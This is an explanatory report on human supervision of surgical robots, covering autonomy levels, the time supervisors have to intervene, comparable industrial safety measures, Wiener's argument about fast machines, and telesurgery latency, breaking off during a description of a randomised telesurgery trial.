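# Speed and the duration of risk in real-time human-machine systems, with robot-assisted surgery as the example

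## How surgeons and robots share control of an operation

A surgical robot holds and moves instruments in or on a patient's body. In most operations a surgeon steers it by hand, but some robots can carry out a step by themselves while a surgeon watches. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have built an experimental one for cutting tissue near kidney tumours. Suppose such a robot is working a few millimetres from a tumour and its cutting tool starts to drift towards the tumour. The surgeon must see the drift on the screen, recognise it as an error rather than a planned turn, and press a stop control, and the robot must then come to rest. If the tool reaches the tumour before all this happens, a watching surgeon could not have prevented the harm. The same problem can arise with any machine that acts faster than the person supervising it can judge.

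*Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first surgical robot to 1985, when engineers developed one for brain biopsies. The paper also cites a rise in the share of general surgery that used a robot, from 1.8% in 2012 to 15.1% in 2018.

### The control loop

Every surgical robot works in a loop in which a command goes out to the instrument and information about what the instrument did comes back. With the da Vinci, the best-known system, the surgeon sits at a console in the operating room, grips two hand controllers and looks at a three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient.

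The control loop begins when the surgeon moves the controllers. The console records the movement and sends it to a computer, which scales it down and filters out tremor. The computer then calculates how the robot's joints must turn to put the instrument tip where the surgeon wants it. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* (Shaikh, Fitschen and colleagues, 2026) gives the tip's position and orientation, x, as a function of the joint angles, θ. Calculating x = f(θ) is easy, but the computer must solve the reverse problem, θ = f⁻¹(x), called inverse kinematics, which for some positions has several solutions or none. In keyhole surgery, the instrument's shaft must also pivot around the small incision without dragging on it.

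Motors then turn the joints, the instrument moves, and the tissue stretches or separates. The camera sends video of the result to the console, and the surgeon adjusts the next movement. When a robot acts alone, software commands replace the surgeon's hand movements, and the surgeon only watches the video.

Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, measured delays in parts of the control loop of a commercial humanoid robot, which they steered through two gallbladder removals in live pigs using ordinary keyhole instruments. The control software had a delay of about 24 milliseconds, including about 11 for inverse kinematics. The tool moved about 156 milliseconds after the operator's hand, so most of the delay arose outside the software, presumably in the communication link and the arms themselves. The team timed the hand and the tool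 with an external camera, so this figure excludes the time the picture took to travel back to the operator. Shaikh and colleagues regard the communication delay as negligible on purpose-built systems, where a cable joins the console and robot in the same room.

Surgeons need a fraction of a second to react even to a signal they expect, and often much longer to recognize that a normal-looking movement is going wrong. Software that takes 24 milliseconds for each pass through the control loop can complete about forty passes in a second. This difference in speed does little harm while the surgeon's hand supplies the commands, because the software has nothing to carry out until the hand moves. When the software generates the commands itself, the machine can keep cutting while the surgeon is still deciding whether to intervene.

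The quality of the feedback a surgeon receives matters as well as its speed. *The robotic PIANO* (Marano, Barone and colleagues, 2026), a review of how surgeons and teams work with these machines, notes that many robots provide a detailed picture but little direct sense of force. Surgeons judge how hard they are pulling by watching the tissue deform, so blood or smoke in front of the camera can hide both the anatomy and the signs of force. Manufacturers are working on force feedback. The da Vinci 5 received European clearance in September 2026 for instruments that let the surgeon feel pushing and pulling through the controls, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026).

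### Teleoperation, shared control and supervised autonomy

In teleoperation, the robot copies a person's movements as the person makes them. Da Vinci surgery is the standard example. The surgeon can change the direction, depth or speed of a cut at any moment, or decide not to cut at all, and the instrument stops soon after the surgeon's hand does. Teleoperation works the same way over long distances. *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* (Kelly, 2026) describes operations in which the surgeon is often hundreds of miles from the patient.

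During teleoperation, the surgeon at the console has no direct access to the patient, so the ability to intervene belongs partly to the assistants at the bedside, who exchange instruments, apply suction and step in when a device fails. Marano and colleagues contrast steady stitching, where it helps to have one person directing the camera and several instruments, with sudden heavy bleeding. When such bleeding occurs, the console surgeon may have to hand functions to the bedside team immediately, and holding on to them can delay the rescue.

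In shared control, a person and a machine shape the same movement at the same time. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, a July 2026 article, explains that some robots for dental implants work this way. The clinician holds the drill's handpiece throughout, while a robotic arm steadies it and restricts where it can go. The clinician can still advance, pause or withdraw the drill, but the arm is there to prevent movement off the planned line. If the plan is wrong, the arm will hold the drill to the wrong line, and the clinician has to stop and correct the plan.

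Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task itself while a person watches and can stop it. The TSolution One, a robot for hip and knee replacement, already works this way in clinical use. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes how the robot's software designs a procedure around the patient's anatomy, after which the robot mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. The surgeon can change anything in the plan before milling starts. During milling, the surgeon can only let the robot continue or interrupt it, and interrupting it does not restore bone that the tool has already removed.

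This arrangement took hold early in bone surgery because bone is rigid. Once the surgeon has matched the plan to the patient's position, the plan stays accurate for as long as the bone stays still. Soft tissue shifts, bleeds and changes shape under the instrument, which can make a plan inaccurate. Some systems still use the arrangement on soft tissue. The AquaBeam, for example, removes prostate tissue with a robotically controlled waterjet after the team has completed a treatment map from camera and ultrasound images.

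### Levels of autonomy

Researchers usually rate the autonomy of surgical robots on a scale from 0 to 5, which Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017. Lee and colleagues applied a version of it to robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. They found 49 such robots in 37,981 records from 2015 to 2023. The table gives their counts. Its descriptions also draw on *Palpation sensing for robotic-assisted surgery* (December 2025), which sets out the whole scale.

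| Level | Division of work | Robots in the 2024 review | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The surgeon uses manual tools | Outside the count | Ordinary keyhole surgery |
| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon keeps continuous control and the robot helps | 42 (86%) | Da Vinci |
| 2: task autonomy | The robot carries out a specific task on instruction | 4 (8%) | AquaBeam |
| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot generates a plan for the patient and acts on it under the surgeon's oversight | 3 (6%) | TSolution One |
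| 4: high autonomy | The robot plans and carries out sequences of tasks with minimal human input | 0 | None |
| 5: full autonomy | The robot performs whole procedures independently | 0 | None |

These counts are as of the end of 2023 and cover products rather than operations, so a da Vinci model used in thousands of hospitals counts the same as a specialised machine with a handful of users. Only 19 of the 49 robots had accompanying data from clinical testing, although all three at Level 3 did.

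The levels also correspond loosely to the three forms of control. The dental robot that guides a clinician's hand is at Level 1, as is the da Vinci, which follows the surgeon's hand instead of constraining it. Lee and colleagues put the TMINI, another hand-held tool, at Level 2. It is used in knee surgery and automatically compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand. Shared control can therefore appear at Level 1 or Level 2.

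Researchers disagree about the upper end of the scale. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, argue that Level 4 has been in clinical use for years. They place robotic bone milling at that level, although Lee and colleagues put it at Level 3. They also include laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye before the laser reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence. They describe the pacemaker as effectively Level 5, since it senses and acts for years without a clinician's involvement. Gumbs and colleagues give most weight to whether a machine or a hand alters the tissue, while Lee and colleagues give more weight to who makes the decisions and stress that the surgeon reviews and approves what current Level 2 and Level 3 robots will do.

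Both points are fair, but the exact rating matters less for intervention than it might seem. On either rating, the surgeon in charge of a bone-milling robot has approved a plan and is now watching the robot carry it out. Gumbs and colleagues are right that this is already ordinary practice, but that does not show that a robot could do the same in soft tissue, where it would have to respond to changes that no one had programmed in advance.

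### Surgical robots in late 2026

Teleoperation still dominates. Intuitive (2026), the maker of the da Vinci, reported 12,094 installed systems at the end of September 2026, 12% more than a year earlier, and said da Vinci procedures had grown by about 14% over the same period. Competitors also sell teleoperated robots. Medtronic (2026) announced the first commercial US operation with its Hugo robot in February, a prostate removal at the Cleveland Clinic, and said the system was available in more than 35 countries.

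Robots that decide and act on their own in soft tissue remain experimental. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, an August 2026 review, still relies on the counts by Lee and colleagues and reports no clinical deployment at Level 4 or 5. Marano and colleagues note that experimental robots have joined sections of intestine under supervision in controlled conditions. SRT-H, another Johns Hopkins system, completed a gallbladder-removal procedure on eight organs outside the body. Neither result shows how such a robot would handle an unexpected bleed in a patient.

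Regulators are nevertheless preparing for more autonomy. In September 2026 the FDA published a 50-page draft of what it wants manufacturers to show before they sell a surgical robot. The draft includes criteria for stability and for latency, the delay between a command and its visible effect (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The agency also scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December on evaluating the benefits and risks of robots with autonomous or remote capabilities (FDA, 2026, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*).

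### Speed, intervention and the spread of risk over time

A level of autonomy describes how person and machine divide the work, but not how many seconds the person has when something goes wrong. That interval is the intervention window, which runs from the first sign of trouble to the moment when harm can no longer be prevented. The intervention time is how long the person takes to notice, understand, decide and act, plus how long the machine takes to respond. Supervision can prevent a particular harm only if the intervention time fits inside the window. The first question to ask of any arrangement in which a person oversees a fast machine is how speed affects that fit.

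Risk also extends over time, which is called the temporal extension of risk. A fault may exist before the robot moves, expose the patient to danger during the operation, and cause harm that appears or grows afterwards. The humanoid robot in the pig study provides a small example of the earliest stage. The makers of its instruments do not publish their exact dimensions, so Liang and colleagues had to measure them by hand. In bench tests, the tool tip kept to a straight line within about 1.3 millimetres, but when the team commanded a circle 80 millimetres across, it typically strayed by about 10 millimetres. They traced the inaccuracy mainly to the robot's geometric model, which included the hand measurements. The error was therefore in the system before there was any movement for a supervisor to watch. At the latest stage, a cut that leaves cancer cells behind can look normal on the screen,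 and the surgeon may learn of it only when a pathologist examines the tissue days later.

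## The time available to intervene and the time a person needs

A person who can stop a machine may still stop it too late. The intervention window closes at the last moment when a completed response would still prevent the harm, so a surgeon who presses the stop control at the very end of it is too late if the robot needs another half-second to come to rest. With the intervention time split into its parts, intervention works only if

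*detection + decision + action + signal delay + stopping time < intervention window*

Decision time here includes working out what the sign means. Signal delay is the time the picture takes to reach the person plus the time the command takes to reach the machine. Stopping time is how long the machine takes to stop once the command arrives.

Often the harm consists of a tool reaching a place it must not touch. The window is then roughly the clearance divided by the speed:

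*W ≈ d / v*

The time available to intervene is *d / v*, where *d* is the distance between the tool and the forbidden place when the first sign appears, and *v* is the speed at which the tool closes that distance. A hypothetical supervisor needs one second to notice a drift, one second to judge it and half a second to reach the stop control, or 2.5 seconds in total. A tool that is 10 mm away and moving at 5 mm/s arrives in 2 seconds, before the supervisor can stop it. At 2 mm/s it takes 5 seconds, which leaves 2.5 seconds to spare. If the whole intervention takes a time *T*, the tool must move more slowly than *d / T*, which is 4 mm/s for this supervisor at that distance.

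### A robot that removes kidney tumours

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) provides real distances and speeds from tests of the experimental Johns Hopkins robot on model kidneys. In a partial nephrectomy, a surgeon removes a tumour with a layer of healthy tissue around it (the margin) and leaves the rest of the kidney in place. If there are cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue (a positive surgical margin), some of the cancer may still be in the patient.

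A scan made before the operation shows where the tumour lies, but the tissue stretches and shifts once cutting begins, so the scan no longer matches it. The later cuts also pass underneath the tumour, where healthy tissue hides it from view. For these cuts, surgeons rely on their memory of the scan and what they can see of the surface.

The robot captures a new image before each cut. One of its two arms carries a depth camera and an electrosurgical needle, which cuts with electric current. The other arm grips the tumour with a suction cup and lifts it. The camera records the visible surface as a cloud of points, and a neural network estimates what lies beneath, labelling each point inside the kidney as tumour, margin or healthy tissue. The team trained separate networks for each patient on simulated kidneys. The training data for the deep cuts included about 10,000 simulated states of cutting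 and stretching. Capturing the image, picking out the kidney and running the network take about 0.35 seconds in total.

The robot first cuts a ring around the tumour, 10 mm deep, and then works underneath it in slices 3 mm apart. After each slice the arm swings back to take another picture, and the software draws up a new plan for a supervisor to approve. The robot does not update its picture of the anatomy while the needle is cutting, so the person watching has to notice if a cut strays towards the tumour.

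The team cast 16 model kidneys in hydrogel, copying the shapes from four patients' scans. Hydrogel is water-based and conducts electricity, so it can be cut electrosurgically. The robot operated on eight of the models. A simpler version of the robot operated on four; it took one picture at the start and treated the tumour and margin as moving rigidly with the suction cup. A urologic surgeon using hand tools operated on the remaining four.

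The robot removed all eight tumours with negative margins, in 77 cuts. It aimed for a 6 mm margin and was off by 1.61 mm on average. At their closest, its cuts were 2.17 mm from the tumour on average. The surgeon also achieved negative margins every time, took under 4 minutes on average compared with the robot's 12, and removed less than half as much kidney tissue, but cut closer to the tumour, coming within 0.57 mm on average. The simpler version failed in all four attempts. It cut into three tumours, and a supervisor halted the fourth attempt because the needle had come too close to the suction cup.

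The successful robot also had help. Supervisors asked for a new plan 20 times, and someone had to reattach the suction cup by hand three times.

Eight negative margins are only modest evidence of reliability. Kilmer and colleagues cite a positive-margin rate of 5.5% for real partial nephrectomies, and a robot with that rate would produce eight negative margins in a row about 64% of the time (0.945⁸). The comparison with the simpler version is more convincing because both versions used the same arms and needle, so the new images taken between cuts probably explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

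### Three seconds for the supervisor

The robot's control software sets a speed limit for the tool that depends on the tool's position. Kilmer and colleagues calculate that the cutting limit of 2 mm/s gives a supervisor about 3 seconds to respond across a 6 mm margin. Only that time in the table below comes from their paper. The others are the distance divided by the speed.

| Speed limit | Where it applies | Time to cross 6 mm | Time left after a 1.61 mm deviation |
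|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm/s | Cutting, or moving inside tissue | 3 s | 2.2 s |
| 5 mm/s | Near tissue without touching it | 1.2 s | 0.9 s |
| 60 mm/s | Free space | 0.1 s | 0.07 s |

The lower two rows are hypothetical, because the software does not permit those speeds inside tissue. They show how much the supervisor depends on the software's speed limit. At the robot's open-air speed, the needle would cross the whole margin before anyone could react.

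In the last column, the needle has already strayed towards the tumour by the robot's average error, so only 4.39 mm remains. This is somewhat pessimistic for a typical cut, because the average error also includes places where the robot cut too far from the tumour, and overall it left slightly more margin than planned. But at its closest, the cut was on average only 2.17 mm from the tumour, a distance that a needle turning towards the tumour would cover in about 1.1 seconds.

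The 3-second figure also assumes that the needle heads straight for the tumour, whereas the planned cuts run alongside it. A needle that veered off at 30 degrees to the tumour's surface would approach it at half the speed and take 6 seconds. However, the calculation also counts the time needed to cross the full 6 mm. If the needle has to move a millimetre off course before the drift is visible on the screen, half a second passes before the supervisor can notice it.

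The machine accounts for very little of the intervention time. When a supervisor halts the motion from a computer, one of several ways to stop the robot, the arm's controller applies the stop within one control period. That period is 2 milliseconds for the cutting arm and 8 milliseconds for the arm with the suction cup. At 2 mm/s, a tool travels 0.016 mm in 8 milliseconds. Even if the arm then took a tenth of a second to settle, it would move at most 0.2 mm more.

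More than 99% of the 3 seconds is therefore left for the person. A faster brake would hardly help, but a slower needle or an earlier sign of trouble would. The invented supervisor from the start of this section, who needs 2.5 seconds, would succeed with the full margin but fail after a 1.61 mm deviation. Kilmer and colleagues calculated their figure from distance and speed without timing anyone, so it does not show whether real supervisors need more or less than 2.5 seconds. The nearest evidence is measured takeover times, mostly from driving.

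### Related measures in engineering

Engineers in process industries such as chemicals and oil refining use the process safety time to work out how long a safety response may take. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) quotes the international standard IEC 61511, which defines it as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if no safety function acts. The paper estimates this time by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by the rate of change. This is the same calculation as clearance divided by speed, with temperature, pressure or liquid level in place of distance.

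Akintoye and Harrow give the example of a gas compressor with an alarm at 80°C and a design limit of 120°C. If the temperature rose by 4°C a minute (an invented rate), the operator would have 10 minutes to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, the same steps a surgeon goes through. Akintoye and Harrow cite an industry guideline that allows at least 20 to 30 minutes for an operator's response to a safety alarm. They simulated three faults in a plant that makes para-xylene, an industrial chemical, and found that all three would become dangerous well before that. They concluded that an alarm could not count as an effective layer of protection against any of them.

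Twenty minutes seems very generous next to the surgical supervisor's 3 seconds, but the jobs differ. A control-room operator may have to trace the cause of an alarm and pick the right remedy from many, while the supervisor of the kidney robot only has to recognise a bad movement and stop it. Still, the plant engineers started from the minimum time a person needs to respond and rejected the arrangement when the process was too fast for that. The 3-second figure is instead the time the robot's speed leaves the supervisor.

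Even specialists have trouble saying exactly where the process safety time begins and ends. In IEC 61508, a more general standard for electronic safety systems, the interval ends when the protective action has to be complete, according to Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*. The intervention window ends at the same point. In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the IEC 61511 committee complained that people often misuse the term and said the committee was adding another, maximum equipment response time, to make clear how quickly the equipment itself must respond.

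Car makers use a measure called the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives its definition in the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The vehicle's safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react within that interval. The paper notes that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement for when the hazardous event begins. The end of the intervention window is also a matter of judgement, since people may disagree about when harm became unavoidable.

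Both of these engineering measures usually start at the fault, whereas the intervention window starts at the first sign a person can perceive. The difference is the time the fault stays hidden:

*intervention window = time from fault to point of no return − time the fault stays hidden*

A machine can therefore have an ample fault-tolerant time interval and still leave its supervisor almost no time to intervene. If a fault takes 5 seconds to cause harm but a person can notice it only after 4, the person has 1 second to respond, while software that reads the right sensor has all 5.

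Factory safety engineers turn the calculation round and solve for distance. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) defines the separation distance as the minimum distance between a protective device, such as a light curtain, and the dangerous part of a machine, so that the machine stops before a person can reach it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* sets out the formula:

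*S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z*

*K* is the person's approach speed, 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand. *T* is the time the whole system takes to respond. *D_DS* allows for how far a hand or arm can get past the device before triggering it, and *Z* covers other factors such as measurement error. If the machine needs half a second to stop, a walking person covers 800 mm in that time, so the light curtain must stand at least that far away before adding the two allowances.

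In this formula the person is the moving object and the machine has to react. *T* consists of the control system's response time, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. It does not include human reaction time, because the person does not have to notice anything. A surgical supervisor does have to notice what the machine is doing and react, so anyone applying the formula to a surgical robot would have to add human reaction time, which is the slowest component.

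### Wiener's argument about slow people and fast machines

The general worry is much older than these robots. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued in the journal *Science* that the slowness of human action can nullify human control of machines. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The argument runs roughly as follows:

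1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster than people.
2. People may in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but understanding it can take longer than the machine takes to do it.
3. Criticism that comes after the machine has finished is too late to prevent a disaster.
4. People act on feedback, so the power to change a machine's course is not enough. They also need information that tells them when to use it.
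5. When a machine handles incoming data faster than people can follow, that information may reach them too late.
6. People may therefore lose effective control of a machine that they are still able to switch off.

Wiener's simplest example is a car that hits a wall before its driver can react and brake. To support the fourth premise, Wiener compares the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their limbs. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch needs timely information to use it effectively.

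Another example is a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until its owner goes bankrupt, having learned six months too late that production should have stopped. Nothing in this factory has to happen in milliseconds, but even a six-month window to intervene is too short if the owner takes longer than that to learn of the problem.

Wiener wrote that control *may* fail. According to the inequality, it does fail when the intervention time exceeds the window. The second premise matters less when the error is visible. A supervisor can see the kidney robot's needle leaving its path without knowing how the robot's neural network works, just as a driver can brake without understanding the engine. Understanding becomes essential when the movement looks normal and the supervisor could recognize the mistake only by knowing why the machine made it, or by knowing about something out of sight.

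Wiener also concluded that if a machine's action is too fast and irrevocable for people to interrupt, they should be sure beforehand that the purpose they have given it is the one they really want. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) treats Wiener's article as the symbolic start of a new view of people and machines in that decade.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher whose checkers program had learned to beat him, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage, which begins "A machine is not a genie", and Pessimists Archive presents it as a direct retort to Wiener. Samuel held that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have were specified in advance by its programmer or follow from those by the programmer's rules. In his view, a machine puts out only what people have put into it, apart from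 the occasional malfunction.

Samuel may have been right about all of this, but his reply does not address the argument about time. Wiener's car hits the wall even though it has no will. If a programmer specifies everything in advance, the machine also contains the programmer's mistakes from the start, and it can carry them out faster than anyone can correct them. Samuel's exception for malfunctions is also a large one here, because malfunctions are among the main things a supervisor is there to catch. His reply is more effective against the suggestion, elsewhere in Wiener's article, that machines might come to dominate people.

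Samuel was no less critical in his later comments for an editor of Wiener's papers (Samuel, 1981). He described Wiener's later concern with automation as close to paranoid and complained that people were blaming the computer for human failings. He also said the computer was a million times as fast as the brain, but drew no conclusion from this about whether people could intervene in time.

A better objection is that designers choose the speed. If the kidney robot cut at 1 mm/s instead of 2 mm/s, its supervisor would have 6 seconds to intervene. Plant engineers can set an alarm to sound earlier. The ISO standard also defines a safety function for machines that change their speed or path as a person comes near, to keep the necessary distance. On this view, Wiener's problem results from bad design, and the fault lies with whoever let the machine run faster than its supervisor could follow.

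This is largely correct for the kidney robot, but surgeons often clamp the kidney's blood supply while they remove a tumour, so a slower operation leaves the organ without blood for longer. The robot already took about three times as long as the surgeon, although Kilmer and colleagues attribute much of the extra time to the arm's trips between its cutting and imaging positions. Slowing a machine has a similar drawback wherever speed is the reason for using it. Designers also cannot control the speed of events outside the machine, such as bleeding from an artery.

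### Torn vessels and hidden tumours

Suppose a cutting tool moving at 2 mm/s turns towards a blood vessel half a millimetre away. The usual calculation, distance divided by speed, gives the surgeon a quarter of a second to intervene, which is barely enough to react to an expected signal. If the turn is too small to see and the first sign is blood, the surgeon has no time to prevent the tear because it has already happened.

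A second window opens after the tear, because a tear and a dangerous loss of blood are different harms. Its length depends on how fast the patient is bleeding, and the surgical team may have time to press on the vessel or clamp it. Marano and colleagues' advice that a console surgeon hand functions to the bedside team during sudden bleeding applies to this second window. An intervention window therefore has a definite length only for a specified harm. A surgeon may have too little time to prevent the tear but enough to prevent dangerous blood loss. The kidney experiment cannot show how well supervisors would manage either harm, because its hydrogel models did not bleed.

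The hidden tumour is a harder case. Kilmer and colleagues say that pathology results are often the first sign of a bad cut. When they are, they arrive long after the point of no return, so there is no intervention window, whatever the clearance and the speed. Slowing the needle to 0.2 mm/s would stretch its journey across the margin to 30 seconds, but the supervisor would see an apparently normal cut throughout. Dividing clearance by speed gives the window only if somebody can tell that the clearance is shrinking, so for a tumour buried in healthy tissue, 3 seconds is the most a supervisor could have.

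The simpler robot's failures fit this account. It cut into three tumours under human supervision. The experiment's only emergency halt came when two tools got too close together, which anyone watching could see. The supervisors may have let the other attempts continue for the sake of the comparison, so the contrast is only suggestive. But the surgeon's results fit the account too. With both hands on the tools and no machine to supervise, the surgeon still came within a millimetre of every tumour because the boundary was out of sight.

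Better sensing can create a first sign where there was none. The robot's neural network provides some of this sensing by estimating where the tumour lies under the surface. Displaying that estimate during the cut could warn a supervisor that the needle was getting close to the tumour. The warning would depend on the accuracy of the estimate, and during the deep cuts the network misplaced the centre of the tumour by 2.13 mm on average, a distance the needle covers in about a second.

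## Delay between the surgeon's hand and the instrument

In teleoperation the surgeon sees each movement slightly after making it, and until the image updates, guides the instrument using out-of-date information. This delay, or latency, remains even though the surgeon does not have to catch a machine's wrong decisions. It matters most in telesurgery, in which the surgeon operates from another building, city or continent.

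### Where the delay comes from

In telesurgery, the control loop runs across a network. Delay accumulates as computers at each end encode and decode the commands and video, the network carries them, and the robot moves. *Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures* (Wang, Buehler and colleagues, 2025) calls the whole delay from hand to screen teleoperation latency. Network latency is shorter, covering only the time for data to cross the network and a reply to come back.

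Telesurgery teams usually measure the network delay, which can be smaller than the delay added by the robot and the video processing. *Telemedicine and 5G Technologies* describes the standard tool as the "ping" command, which times a packet of data across the network and back. *Haptic Feedback Reduces Telesurgery Operators' Reaction Times Compared to Conventional Stimulation* (Labunskas, Dambrauskas and colleagues, 2026) puts video encoding and decoding at about 70 milliseconds (ms). In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2026), a network round trip averaged 0.29 ms, but the instrument tip trailed its commanded position by about 230 ms because the robot's own controller was slow to respond.

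Distance sets a lower limit on network latency. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a 2,800 km link needs at least 28 ms for the round trip. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a latency of 47.5 ms on a link of that length between Beijing and Urumqi, and 20.1 ms on a 1,000 km link between Beijing and Hefei. The route and equipment also affect latency, since two links of roughly 1,300 km had latencies of 22.8 and 30.6 ms.

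In *Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care*, Bartlett, Bianco and colleagues (2026) report a total delay of 78 ms, of which 50 ms came from the robot and 28 ms from the fibre-optic link between Chicago and Bethesda, Maryland. They then added up to 300 ms electronically to imitate a satellite connection, which brought the total to as much as 378 ms.

### Unseen travel

A simple product gives the distance that latency hides from the surgeon:

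*unseen travel = instrument speed × latency*

Suppose a surgeon moves steadily towards a target and stops the moment the screen shows the instrument reaching it. By then the hand has overshot by the distance it covered during the delay, and the instrument will follow. The overshoot is the same whether most of the delay is in sending the command to the instrument or in returning the image to the screen.

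| Latency | What the figure includes | Unseen travel at 2 mm/s | Unseen travel at 50 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.1 ms | Network only, Beijing–Hefei | 0.04 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 47.5 ms | Network only, Beijing–Urumqi | 0.1 mm | 2.4 mm |
| 78 ms | Robot and network, Chicago–Bethesda | 0.16 mm | 3.9 mm |
| 378 ms | The same link with 300 ms added | 0.76 mm | 18.9 mm |

The figures in the first two rows are too low because they leave out the delays added by the robot and the video. With another 70 ms for encoding and decoding, the Urumqi link would leave almost 6 mm of movement that the surgeon could not yet see at the higher speed.

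The distance an instrument moves unseen depends as much on its speed as on the delay. An instrument might move at 50 mm/s in a quick sweep through open space, while the Johns Hopkins kidney robot cuts at no more than 2 mm/s. At 2 mm/s, an instrument moves less than 1 mm unseen during the longest delay in the table. That delay would use up less than 0.4 s of the 3 s that the robot's supervisor has to intervene. A surgeon who can accept 1 mm of unseen travel can move at up to 21 mm/s with a delay of 47.5 ms, 5 mm/s with 200 ms, and 2.6 mm/s with 378 ms.

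Surgeons can often slow down for a planned step, but not when they have to follow tissue that moves with the patient's breathing.

### Overshooting, slowing down and waiting

People normally land a practised reach on target because the brain plans the stop in advance and uses sight to make corrections. If a surgeon waited to see the instrument reach the target before stopping, it would overshoot. In the experiment by Labunskas and colleagues, volunteers took about 267 ms to react to a light, and an instrument moving at 50 mm/s covers 13 mm in that time.

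Delay disrupts both the planning of a movement and its correction. In *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation*, Jiang and Chua (2026) draw on earlier experiments to explain why people overshoot. People seem to experience a delay less as lateness than as a change in how far the instrument moves for a given hand movement. Because the instrument trails the hand, it appears to move too little, so the person pushes further.

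Jiang and Chua tested a remedy that makes the instrument move less for each movement of the hand. They calculated the reduction from each person's own reaches:

*gain = average peak reach without delay / average peak reach with delay*

If someone's reach peaks at 10 mm without delay and 12.5 mm with it (invented figures), the gain is 0.8, so the instrument moves 80% as far as usual for the same hand movement. It also moves more slowly, so it travels a shorter distance unseen during the delay.

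Twenty people, three of whom had used the robot before, reached for targets 5 to 15 mm away in a simulator, with delays of 100, 250 and 400 ms. Scaling the motion down reduced their errors, and it helped more as the delay grew. The benefit was smaller when the same people moved rings onto pegs with a real da Vinci research robot, and at 250 ms scaling made the final placement less accurate.

Lim, Richter and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* that the best scaling factor at a given delay differs between users, and they argue for personal settings. Jiang and Chua's tests on a real robot only partly support this, since personal settings had no consistent advantage over an average setting.

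People also slow down without software making them do so. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a mobile robot first slowed significantly when the delay rose from 200 to 300 ms. Their accuracy fell over the same increase, so slowing down did not fully make up for the delay.

With longer delays, operators often adopt a move-and-wait strategy. They move the hand a little, wait for the picture to catch up, and then move again. They see the result of each small step before taking the next, so the instrument never moves unseen for long. But the waiting would add about 76 seconds for a surgeon who made 200 such movements and waited 378 ms after each.

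Ichihara and Miura (2025), in *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, looked for the delay at which people start to compensate. Eight students with no surgical experience stitched a virtual colon five times at each of seven delays from 0 to 300 ms, while near-infrared sensors on the scalp measured activity in the intraparietal sulcus, a fold of the brain that combines what a person sees with where their hands are. The analysis covered seven students because one student's data were too noisy.

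The students took longer as the delay increased across the whole range. Their stitching errors also rose between 0 and 100 ms, but showed no significant upward trend at longer delays. Activity on the left side of the brain, which mainly controls the dominant right hand, fell significantly only between 150 and 300 ms. At 200 and 300 ms, many students alternated between moving and waiting. Ichihara and Miura conclude that people lose precision without noticing at delays of up to about 150 ms, and that they notice and adapt at longer delays.

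If this is right, a short delay could be more dangerous than its length suggests, because the surgeon does not compensate for it. But the evidence is thin. Ichihara and Miura used brain activity to infer what the students noticed, and activity on the right side of the brain fell across the whole range of delays. Seven people are also too few to show that accuracy held steady beyond 100 ms. Experienced surgeons may notice a delay sooner, or already have habits that protect them from it.

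### The randomised trial of telesurgery

The best clinical evidence is the trial by Wang and colleagues, which the *BMJ* published in January 2026. It was the first randomised trial to compare telesurgery with local robotic surgery. The team assigned 36 patients to each, at five Chinese hospitals. All 72 needed either their prostate or part of a kidney removed. For telesurgery, surgeons in Beijing operated on patients in four other cities between 1,000 and 2,800 km away, and surgeons in those cities operated on patients in Beijing. All the surgeons had completed more than 500 robot-assisted operations.

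The trial tested whether telesurgery was non-inferior, meaning that its success rate was lower by no more than a margin set in advance, in this case 10 percentage points. An operation counted as a success if it followed the planned steps, caused no obvious injury to a large blood vessel or neighbouring organ, and needed no switch to another method. An operation postponed because of a malfunction counted as a failure.

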